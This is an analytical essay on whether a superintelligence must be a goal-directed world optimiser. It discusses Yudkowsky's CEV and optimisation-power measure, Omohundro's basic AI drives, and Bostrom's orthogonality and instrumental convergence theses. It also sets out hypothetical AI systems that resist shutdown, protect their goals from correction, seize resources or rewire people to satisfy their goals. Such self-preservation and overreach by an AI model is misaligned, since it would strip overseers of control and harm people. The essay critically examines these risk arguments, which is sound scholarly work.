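# Must a Superintelligence Be an Optimiser? Tools, Oracles and Systems Without Goals

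## What does it mean to say that a system is an optimiser?

An optimiser is a process that reliably finds options ranking high in some ordering. Natural selection and chess programs are optimisers in this sense. Many arguments about the future of AI assume that a superintelligence would be a more consequential kind of optimiser, which prefers some states of the world to others and steers events towards the ones it prefers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. His definition does not mention steering, and people who write about AI risk disagree about whether a system that performed this well would also steer events.

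A 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature first appeared, illustrates the disagreement. A member who writes as Raemon asked *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* A commenter objected that niceness is the wrong kind of property to look for in a machine, and asked whether the chess program Stockfish is nice. Raemon replied that he was asking something narrower: whether a superintelligent system with control over the solar system would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on beings too weak to trade with it. He added that he was not assuming any particular sort of mind. The commenter answered that Raemon was still conflating "intelligent system" with "optimizer", and traced the mistake to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew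 more and thought faster. As a counterexample, the commenter described a computer that can usually produce the shortest program that outputs a given number, and called it "undeniably superintelligent" but "not a world optimizer at all".

Raemon's question still makes sense as a conditional about what a system would do if it already controlled the solar system and had resources to spend. We can ask this without knowing much about how the system thinks. The question doesn't apply to a machine that prints short programs, because that machine controls nothing and spends nothing. How much the conditional matters depends on whether a superintelligence would be the sort of system that takes control of things, which the commenter doubted.

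An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool AI computes and displays results for a person to use, and does not act on them. An oracle is a system whose only outputs are answers to questions. By these definitions the commenter's machine is a tool, and also an oracle for a single kind of question. "Tool" and "oracle" describe what a system outputs and who acts on it, while "optimiser" describes how the system arrives at its output. The labels can therefore overlap. For example, a chess program that only displays its best move is both a tool and an optimiser over moves.

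### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on optimisation in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the possible outcomes and rank them. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome the process reached, and compare that count with the total:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

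A van driver who can turn left or right at each of ten junctions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, and tossing a coin at every junction makes each route equally likely. If we rank the routes by journey time, a planner that returns the fastest has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits, one for each correct turn. The eighth fastest route scores 7 bits, because eight routes are at least as good and 1,024 ÷ 8 = 128 = 2⁷. A planner guaranteed only to return one of the best eight therefore scores at least 7 bits. The route halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit and the slowest scores none. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

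Counting outcomes is not enough when some are more likely than others to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, instead uses a default probability distribution to calculate the probability that a result at least this good would have happened anyway.

The number depends on the ordering. If we rank the same routes by scenery, the fastest may fall to the bottom and lose its 10 bits. The number depends just as much on the space of possibilities. If we add 1,024 absurd detours, all slower than the original routes, the fastest route is worth 11 bits, although the planner has done nothing new. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else. A commenter on the 2023 review made a related complaint, using the example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible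 world and one that produces a taco. By this measure, whoever presses the first button has vastly more power, though both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures outside small formal domains, and treats the measure as an ideal that practical estimates approximate.

Another difficulty is that an observer can always find some ranking of outcomes under which a system did well. A coin that lands heads did well if heads ranks first. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should attribute preferences to a system only when doing so improves prediction. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts just as well and is simpler. Attributing a preference for winning does improve prediction for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A spectator could predict that it would win without being able to predict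 its moves. A high score can also come from luck, which produces a 10-bit result once in 1,024 tries. As a commenter pointed out, if any optimiser at work would have managed at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none.

The space can contain things other than states of the world. Yudkowsky applies the measure to arrangements of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla and to plans ranked by their expected value. It also works for programs. If the shortest program that outputs some number is 300 bits long, and no other program of that length outputs it, then a machine that finds this program has picked one string among 2³⁰⁰ and exerts 300 bits of optimisation power over strings of that length. The commenter's machine is therefore an extremely powerful optimiser in its choice of a program.

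### Searching and steering

Two kinds of system need separate names. A search optimiser looks through candidates, such as routes, proofs or programs, and returns one that scores well, without trying to influence the world. A world optimiser chooses its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world that it ranks highly.

Their outputs can look the same. A navigation app that reads a map and displays the fastest route is a search optimiser. If its makers then train it to reduce congestion across the city, it might learn to send some drivers the long way round. It would still display routes, but it would choose them based on how drivers will respond. The difference would show if drivers started doing the opposite of what the app recommended. An app that only searches the map would keep displaying the same route, while one that steers traffic would display a different route once it learned of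 the change.

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction. A computer running gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small corrections, is an optimiser in the sense that it solves a computational problem. A person is an optimiser in another sense, because people's actions push their surroundings in a certain direction. Skalse believes that people working on AI safety often conflate the two senses.

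Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation process by how they work. His example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and gets a score for it. It can try any candidate, a bad one wastes only time, and only the final output counts. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path and cannot undo any of it. Each turn changes which turns it can still make. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that uses the same distinction, compares selection to searching for the target with a teleporter, which lets its owner visit any place, look around and return.

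This difference affects how we measure optimisation. A selection process has explicit candidates and an explicit scoring rule, so anyone can compare its output with a random pick. To judge the missile, an observer has to imagine the paths it did not fly, decide what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps infer its target. Demski concludes that judging the missile is much more subjective, though he thinks both notions of optimisation are meaningful.

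Demski's distinction between selection and control does not exactly match the one between search optimisers and world optimisers. Natural selection is selection in his sense, but it tests its candidates, living organisms, in the world itself. His examples still show that searching and steering can each occur without the other. Simulated annealing searches but steers nothing. A plant, rather like an elaborate thermostat, achieves complicated ends in a complicated environment, with no apparent target represented inside it and no sign of a search. Under the definition in the paper Demski was answering, on optimisers that arise inside trained systems, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This sensibly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything, but it also excludes the plant, and Demski is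 less sure that it should.

A chess program does both. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it also searches through many possibilities before each move. Demski writes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful one. The search runs on a model of the environment, so it can do only as well as the model allows, but the controller's success depends on what actually happens. Someone with a strong search optimiser could therefore build a strong world optimiser by adding a model of the world and a rule that scores options by their predicted effects.

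Nobody has settled exactly where the boundary lies. Demski ends by saying he is "still somewhat confused". An answer to the LessWrong question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls it an open research problem and offers a rough test. Under this test, a system is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and despite any obstacles people put in its way.

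Acting under uncertainty also takes more than a ranking of outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and an agent that must choose between two gambles. The first gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D; the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles average 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble is better, with an average of 3. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in this way, and an expected utility maximiser is a system that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The commenter observes that gradient descent doesn't need a utility function, since it only has to follow the slope downwards.

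Searching for an answer is different from steering the world, though the two are easy to confuse. A deep search needs some way to rank its candidates, but it does not follow that it ranks states of the world. In the 2024 thread, a member called tailcalled argued that simple software is too easy to exploit to provide security, so security takes very deep searches for robust methods. Tailcalled added that a deep search needs a guiding principle, "i.e. a utility function", and that utility maximisers bring the standard safety problems with them. This argument needs the further premise that a system can find good defences only by scoring them on what they would do to real adversaries. Such a premise is plausible for security, but much less so for finding short programs.

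### Definitions of intelligence with and without goals

Whether a superintelligence has to be a world optimiser depends in part on what one means by intelligence. *What is Intelligence?* sets out the working definition used at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It cites a 2007 finding by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that existing definitions converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". MIRI interprets this as an agent's power to optimise the world according to its preferences, and adds that if two agents achieve the same thing and one needs far more resources to do it, the other is more intelligent. The result is Yudkowsky's formula, "efficient cross-domain optimization".

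Both qualifiers narrow the definition. Without "efficient", as a reader of *Optimization* noticed, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything. Similarly, Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers get their results with vastly less time and material. "Cross-domain" distinguishes humans from a machine that can only play chess.

Legg and Hutter's wording settles the matter because it scores only agents with goals, so a system without goals can't be rated at all. Yudkowsky's phrase, taken literally, is more permissive, since the domains might be programs and proofs. But he explains it by saying that he expects a powerful intelligence to steer reality into regions that rank higher in its preferences.

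MIRI defends its definition by saying that performance can be measured from outside and is usually what people care about, for instance when they ask whether an AI could replace human workers. This is a good reason to measure performance but a weak reason to bring in goals, since an examiner can mark a proof without knowing what its author wants. Yudkowsky gives a better reason in *Optimization*, where he says that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He can reasonably use this notion to pick out the systems he worries about, but that is not evidence that every highly capable system is one of them.

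Some definitions of intelligence don't mention goals. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objects that these are resources a system uses and shouldn't be counted as achievements. The objection is sound, but it applies only to definitions that measure inputs. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, also without mentioning goals. A system that answered questions in science, law and strategy better than any expert could qualify even if it did nothing between questions.

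However, "virtually all domains of interest" presumably includes running a company or negotiating a treaty, and doing those things well means steering events. A system might be able to do them but act only when asked, or it might only tell people what to do. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear which of these is enough to meet the definition. It is also not obvious that the commenter's machine meets it, since the machine appears to do only one thing.

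### Three claims

If a system reliably gives excellent answers, those answers rank high in some ordering, so a superintelligence would trivially be an optimiser of some kind. The disputed claim is that a superintelligence must be a world optimiser, and this could mean any of three things.

It could be a claim about the meaning of words. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, then a superintelligence has goals by definition, and the commenter's machine is not intelligent, however impressive its output. No machine could be a counterexample. But we can't use the definition to predict whether a system that a laboratory builds to outperform every human scientist will have goals, since the system might have none and simply not count as intelligent.

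The claim that a superintelligence must be an optimiser could mean that no system could possibly outperform humans in virtually all domains without choosing its outputs for their effects on the world. A single counterexample would refute this, even one too expensive for anyone to build. The commenter offered the program-finder as such a counterexample. A mathematical argument from rational choice would have to establish this version of the claim, if any such argument can.

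The claim could also be about likelihood, meaning that a superintelligence will probably be a world optimiser given how people build AI and what they want from it. The relevant evidence would then be training methods, customers and the behaviour of existing systems, and a merely possible machine would count for little. Seth Herd made a similar argument about niceness when he answered Raemon in the 2024 thread. He wrote that earlier debates had covered all possible minds, and that people could do much better by looking at the kinds developers are likely to build first, which he expected to grow out of language models. Similarly, even if the commenter's machine that finds shortest programs would be a superintelligence without goals, a company that wants an AI to run its business has a reason to build something else.

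## Where do coherent extrapolated volition and later risk arguments assume an optimiser?

The commenter who proposed the program-finder blamed Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for first confusing intelligent systems with optimisers. The paper's opening page gives the charge some support. Yudkowsky warns there that his terminology is misleading. He still calls the system an "Artificial Intelligence" or a "superintelligence", but thinks "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Friendly AI was his name for the project of building a superintelligence that is good for humanity.

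He divides the project into three parts. The engineers have to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system", so that the system keeps the same aim while it rewrites its own code. They have to choose something nice for it to do. The hardest part is designing a framework for the aim that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species. His example of failure is an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up with a utility function it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. All three parts concern a system that has a goal and acts on it.

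CEV is his proposal for the second part. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to everyone at once. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes strongly agree.

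### Predicting wishes and carrying them out

CEV therefore gives the AI two jobs. The first is to work out what people would want. Yudkowsky imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what that person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for fifty. Its answers would be probabilities. For instance, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition if it could extrapolate them perfectly. He wants to pose the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of fact, for which "simple Bayesian intelligence suffices", meaning the ability to revise probabilities correctly in the light of evidence. Although this job would be extraordinarily difficult, a predictor, a system that only outputs probabilities, could in principle do it without trying to steer the world.

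The other job is to bring about what people would want. Yudkowsky calls this "influence" and defines it as acts, optimisation pressures and transformations in the service of goals on which people's extrapolated wishes agree. This takes a world optimiser, because the system must choose its actions for their effects. He notes that ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes less influence than steering humanity into one, and the measure of optimisation power he proposed in 2008 gives the same ordering. If there are 1,024 equally likely futures, reaching a particular one takes log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits, while avoiding it takes log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1,023), or about 0.0014 bits.

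Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want the system to "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result, rather than maximise. It would give civilisation emergency first aid and leave the rest to humanity. More outcomes would then be acceptable, but the system would still act to bring one of them about.

Within days of writing the rules about influence, Yudkowsky decided that they described one society people might enjoy living in, and that the AI's initial design might not need them. The initial design only has to find out what humanity would want someone to build, a request he phrases as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." He suggests the result might be a legislative procedure or a constitution rather than an AI. If people would rather not have their extrapolated wishes carried out, the system replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down in an orderly way.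 If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down instead of guessing.

On this revised account, the system resembles an oracle that answers one enormous question, except that it then carries out the answer. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" between the two steps, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no before the programmers set the system irrevocably in motion. The prediction would therefore be complete before anyone or anything acted on it, and people could in principle read it and act on it themselves.

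Yudkowsky considered having the system talk to people about its conclusions and advised against it. He guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking a machine what they would eventually believe. He wanted one that would "shut up and help". This is a reason to build a system that acts, but it is based on a view about what is good for people, not on what intelligence requires.

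In June 2004 a reader, Michael Roy Ames, suggested separating the jobs more cleanly. The extrapolated volition would be data about what humans want, and an optimisation process would use the data to get from the present situation to a better one. Yudkowsky (2004) rejected this in *Re: Collective Volition*, replying that an AI with a fixed goal of satisfying human wishes could alter people to make their wishes easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its own decision process as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide.

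His reply is a good reason not to give the system a fixed instruction to satisfy whatever wishes it finds, but it doesn't show that finding them requires steering. The question of what humanity would decide under ideal conditions still has an answer, and a system that only printed that answer would be a predictor. Yudkowsky's system steers because it adopts the answer as its own decision and carries it out.

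### Did Yudkowsky confuse intelligence with optimisation?

Several passages support the commenter's charge. Yudkowsky uses the label "Really Powerful Optimization Process" for systems with very different abilities. In one answer to a reader, such a process might predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. In another, written for people who asked where a CEV would get its power, it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". The shared label makes it easy to assume that a system with one ability has the other. Yudkowsky links to two other works, but he offers no argument in this paper that great intelligence brings such power.

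Yudkowsky also assumes that careless builders would produce world optimisers. He warns that, as things stand, tiny smiley faces will replace the Earth at a date nobody knows. Someone who trains a system to recognise or produce smiles might instead get a system that does only that, and does it very well. Yudkowsky doesn't explain here why training would give the system a goal about the solar system.

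Other passages suggest that he was stipulating what he meant to build. In the opening note, he renames "the Friendly Thingy", the system his project is about, without making any claim about intelligent systems in general. Using a broad term for one particular system doesn't mean he confused the two. He also lists ways to destroy humanity by accident, including a self-modifying system that "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", such as directed evolution. So he knew that a powerful system might have no stable goal, though he expected it to be deadly too.

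Yudkowsky also didn't equate intelligence with maximising a utility function. In his reply to Ames, he states that humans, the standard example of intelligence, don't run on expected utility at all. He regarded a maximiser with a constant utility function as a problem to solve, because it wouldn't let anyone correct the function. He was looking for a design that people could correct and that would remain correctable as it changed itself, which he would have had no reason to do if he had thought every intelligent system had to be that kind of maximiser.

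Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* treats autonomy even more clearly as a choice. It describes CEV as a target for an autonomous superintelligence on an open-ended mission, and only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align it. It recommends that the first advanced AI instead be a "Task AGI", which performs a limited task. Such a system would still act on the world, so it isn't an example of intelligence without steering. But if developers can choose how open-ended a system's mission is, superintelligence alone doesn't determine that.

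The charge therefore fails against the CEV proposal. Yudkowsky wanted a world optimiser because he planned to have a machine carry out humanity's wishes, and he said so on the first page. The charge has more force against the accompanying account of the danger, in which other people's superintelligences are also world optimisers, because he needed an argument for that and didn't give one in the paper.

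### From superintelligence to superoptimiser

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explicitly replaced the term "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is "very capable of achieving its goals (whatever they are)" in many environments. They worried that people associate intelligence with good qualities and so expect a very intelligent machine to be good. Their example was the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than humans, citing lower crime rates among people with higher IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm called a superoptimizer's capability "optimization power", by which they meant expected performance across many goals, not Yudkowsky's count of bits.

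The new name works as intended, because readers are unlikely to expect a superoptimiser to be modest. A machine that maximises paperclips has no reason to decide that it has made enough. Muehlhauser and Helm then consider several moral theories that a programmer might install as the goal. A superoptimiser that minimises human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead don't suffer. One that maximises the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier to arrange than a utopia for people whose desires conflict.

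These examples depend on an assumption that Muehlhauser and Helm state in a footnote. When they discuss an advanced AI's goal system, they mean a future design with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, not the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn to maximise a reward signal. They argue that such an agent might take control of its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. They concede in another footnote that even the optimisation notion of intelligence is incomplete.

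Muehlhauser and Helm are open about this, and their conclusion about moral theories follows reasonably well for the systems they describe. But "superintelligence" covered any machine much smarter than the smartest human, while their new term, "superoptimiser", covers only machines with goals. A reader who accepts the argument about superoptimisers and then goes back to saying "superintelligence" has assumed, without noticing, that every superintelligence has goals.

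LessWrong readers were arguing about this at about the same time. One complained that calling an AI a "really powerful optimization process" assumes the conclusion, like trying to settle whether the Moon is made of cheese by giving it a new name with "cheese" in it. Another gave the example of a program that improves an aeroplane wing by running a fluid simulator a vast number of times and keeping the best design. People call the program an optimiser, the commenter said, and then imagine that it optimises real wings, but it can't make a vast number of real wings to test. To improve a real wing in the same way, a system would need a model of the world, a way to connect its symbols to actual objects and a way to get the wing built.

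The same commenter argued that hardly anything people call intelligent fits the definition of a process that changes its environment to reach a predetermined result. Programs that design circuits don't act on their environment. Humanity has changed its environment enormously, but no ancient Egyptian could have said what result it was working towards.

Defenders of the label had two replies. One was that "artificial intelligence" is misleading too, because it makes people imagine something like a human, and that giving a concept a new name doesn't amount to claiming that it applies to anything. This is fair when a writer uses the name only for systems that have already met the definition. The other reply was that the gap between simulation and reality is smaller than it looks. If a system's model of the world is accurate enough, the system can search entirely inside the model for the action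 with the best consequences, then output that action and so affect the world.

The second reply is right that a search inside a good model can steer the world, but only if the candidates are actions and their scores depend on what those actions would do. The wing program searches over shapes and scores them by their lift and drag in a simulated fluid. Running it on a faster computer would give better shapes without changing what it searches over. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers that a search steers the world just because it is powerful.

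### Drives and convergent goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that a harmless goal is not enough to make an AI harmless. He identifies several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design".

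His argument begins with goal-seeking systems, which will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. They will try to act like the rational agents of economic theory, and almost all of them will protect their utility functions from change. He draws a conclusion about advanced systems of any design, although his first step covers only systems that seek goals. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a design without goals, unless something else shows that advanced systems must have them.

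Omohundro explains the step from goals to utility functions in a conference talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). A machine that only plays chess can have a simple goal. If its owners also want it to play checkers, it has to decide which game to play and how much weight to give each. A utility function supplies the weights. This explains why a system with conflicting goals needs some way to trade them off, but not why the weights should apply to states of the whole world. The machine could settle the conflict by playing whichever game its owners ask for.

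A commenter in the 2024 thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* questioned some people's assumption that any future agent must end up with exactly one utility function over the physical arrangement of matter. On this view, competitors would beat an agent that also cared about how it acted, for instance, one that refused to do terrible things to others for tiny gains. The commenter replied that competition should then eliminate every goal except reproducing at all costs. If there is room for an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, there should also be room for preferences about how to behave. An agent with such preferences still has goals, but Omohundro's drives would influence its actions less.

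Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects at an earlier point. It interprets Omohundro as claiming that the AIs we already have are "goal seeking systems" for which the goal always justifies the means, so that a computer set on winning at chess would threaten anything in its way. An ordinary chess program doesn't behave like this. It searches over moves on the board, which don't include unplugging a rival or buying more hardware. Omohundro could answer that his abstract concerns "sufficiently advanced" systems, but he would then have to explain why becoming more advanced would make a program start to rank events off the board.

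The best-known statement of the idea is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention goals, so applying the two theses to every superintelligence requires the further assumption that every superintelligence is an agent.

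The orthogonality thesis can't supply this addition. It pairs levels of intelligence with final goals, so it doesn't cover a system with no final goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical mathematical ideals and as physically possible machines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such arguments in general as meant to support the very weak thesis that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. These arguments answer people who think a superintelligence would have to be kind, but they don't show how likely one is to have goals at all.

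### The argument step by step

Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims combine with the examples of badly chosen goals into an argument for danger:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
2. It will have a final goal about the state of the world, and will choose its actions to achieve that goal.
3. For most such goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources.
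4. A superintelligence will recognise this and will be able to do all three, even if people try to stop it.
5. Most of the goals its builders might give it, on purpose or by accident, don't include enough concern for people to outweigh these advantages.
6. Therefore, a superintelligence will probably resist shutdown and take resources that people need, unless its builders find a way to prevent this.

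Premise 3, instrumental convergence, has a good informal case behind it. A system whose goal is to keep a museum's paintings safe for a thousand years can't guard them if someone switches it off. If someone changes its goal to selling the paintings, it will stop protecting them. With more money, it could buy better locks and a second building. This reasoning doesn't depend on paintings and would also work for a system whose goal was to grow wheat. Later papers prove versions of the premise for some mathematical models of agents.

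Premise 3 has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and the weaker of two AIs with the same goal, which might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. All three have goals, so they are not exceptions to premise 2. Even where premise 3 holds, it gives a system a reason to seek resources that other reasons can outweigh. The museum's guardian might decide that stealing money would bring the police and put the paintings at risk. Premise 4 matters because the police are less of a threat to a system that nobody can stop.

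The examples of the smiley faces and the superoptimiser that abolishes suffering support premise 5. They show how a goal that sounds harmless can be achieved in terrible ways, but not how often training would produce such goals.

The argument assumes a world optimiser in premise 2, which has much less support than the premises around it. Muehlhauser and Helm make the premise true by definition, Omohundro starts from systems that already seek goals, and Bostrom states his theses for agents. Other writers have since tried to argue for it, some from theorems about rational choice and others from the claim that a system can't learn to solve long tasks without coming to want things.

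Premise 3 gives little reason for alarm without premise 2. A program that searches for mathematical proofs would find more of them with a thousand extra computers, but it will not try to acquire those computers unless it compares actions by their effects on the world and acquiring computers is one of the actions it compares. Similarly, switching the program off may prevent it from finding a proof, but a program that ranks only proofs does not rank being switched off as worse than continuing.

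## Would a machine that finds shortest programs be a superintelligence without goals?

The LessWrong commenter's example was a computer that, given a number, can usually produce the shortest program that outputs it. Mathematicians have studied this task since the 1960s. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Computers store texts, pictures and tables as strings of bits, and we can read any string of bits as a number, so a machine that accepts any number also accepts any file.

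Storing the first million digits of pi takes about 415 kilobytes, because each decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. But a program of a few hundred bytes can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bytes. A million digits from a ten-sided die would almost certainly have no program much shorter than 415 kilobytes. Zip software can't compress the digits of pi any better than the die rolls, because it relies on repeated passages and uneven frequencies, and the digits of pi have neither. *My (Mis)Adventures With Algorithmic Machine Learning* gives the simpler example of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a very short program can print but which contain few repetitions for ordinary compression to exploit.

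The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but a program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program does, so complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant. The constant can be very large, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns. It hardly matters for a million digits of pi, but it can be much larger than the complexity of a twenty-bit string.

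### Why no program can always succeed

No program can return a shortest program for every number. Suppose one did, and call it Find. We could then write a second program that goes through the numbers in order, runs Find on each, and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits. Such a number must exist, because only finitely many programs are a billion bits or shorter. The second program consists of Find, a short loop and the figure of a billion, which takes 30 bits to write. Unless Find is about a billion bits long or longer, the second program is shorter than a billion bits, yet it prints a number that no program that short can print. If Find is that long, we can get the same contradiction by using a larger figure, since doubling the figure adds only one bit to the second program.

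Find fails because some programs run forever. One method is to run all the candidate programs side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed the number so far. Vitányi (2020) proves in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that this method eventually reaches the right answer for every input. But nobody can tell in general when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running might print the number later or might never stop.

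The commenter therefore needed the word "usually". Vitányi also proves that no program can give correct answers for infinitely many inputs and never a wrong one, even if it is allowed to give no answer for the rest. So a machine that usually succeeds on numbers of every size must sometimes return a program that isn't the shortest, without warning. Its users could run the program to check that it prints the right number, but they often couldn't check that no shorter program prints the same number. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a true mathematical theory cannot prove that any string is much more complex than the theory itself, a result that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents as a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

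The machine becomes possible if it only has to handle numbers below some size, though the proof about Find still sets a minimum size for the machine. A program that was right about every number of up to a million bits would have to be roughly a million bits long. That is only 125 kilobytes, so size is not the obstacle. Yudkowsky discusses a similar bound in *Complexity and Intelligence*, for programs that work out whether other programs will ever stop. He points out that the bound is an upper limit on what a program of a given size could achieve, and he expects real programs to fall far short of it.

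### What "usually" could mean

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than 10 bits shorter than those strings. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings have a program more than 10 bits shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter.

For most numbers, then, a program made up of a print instruction and the number itself is nearly as short as any program can be. A student could build a machine that always returned such a program by copying its input after the print instruction. If "usually" refers to numbers chosen at random and "shortest" allows for a few wasted bits, that machine fits the commenter's description of a superintelligence.

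The machine would be more impressive if it gave exact answers, or if it succeeded on numbers with a lot of structure, such as a genome or a century of weather records. Exact answers are hard even for a random-looking number, because showing that the best program saves three bits means ruling out every program that saves more. Structured numbers are the ones people care about, but they are such a tiny fraction of all numbers that a machine could be right about 99.9999% of million-bit numbers and still be wrong about every million-bit file anyone has ever saved.

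When the programs have a time limit, exact answers for random numbers are enough to break most cryptography.

### Time limits and cryptography

Suppose we count only programs that print their output within a fixed number of steps, which depends on the length of the output. The length of the shortest such program for a string is the string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Find is now possible, because we can stop each program when its time is up instead of waiting on one that may run forever. It tries every program in order of length and returns the first that prints the right string in time.

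There are too many programs to try them all. About 10³⁰ programs are exactly 100 bits long, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. A program of a few hundred bytes, like the one for pi, is thousands of bits long. A useful machine would need a much faster method.

Whether a fast method exists is closely connected to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can reverse with more than a negligible chance of success. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) calls the existence of such functions the most important open problem in cryptography. It proves that they exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is "mildly hard-on-average".

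The problem is mildly hard on average if there is some polynomial p(n), such as n², for which every fast algorithm gets at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings wrong once n is large enough. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and it may make random choices. With p(n) = n², it would get at least one in a million of all 1,000-bit strings wrong. The result holds for any polynomial time limit that allows at least slightly more steps than the string has bits, whether the algorithm has to output the shortest program or only its length.

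One half of the proof shows how a good program-finder could break the pseudorandom generators used in cryptography. These generators expand a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. If a generator expands 256 random bits into a million, its output has a short program, consisting of the seed and the generator's code, whereas a truly random string of that length almost certainly has none. Anyone who could measure time-bounded complexity could therefore tell the two apart.

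This argument has a gap, because the generator's outputs are so rare among all million-bit strings that a finder could fail on every one and still be right nearly always. Liu and Pass close the gap by using any one-way function to construct a different kind of generator, whose output is only slightly longer than its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. These outputs are therefore common enough that a finder that is very rarely wrong must get many of them right.

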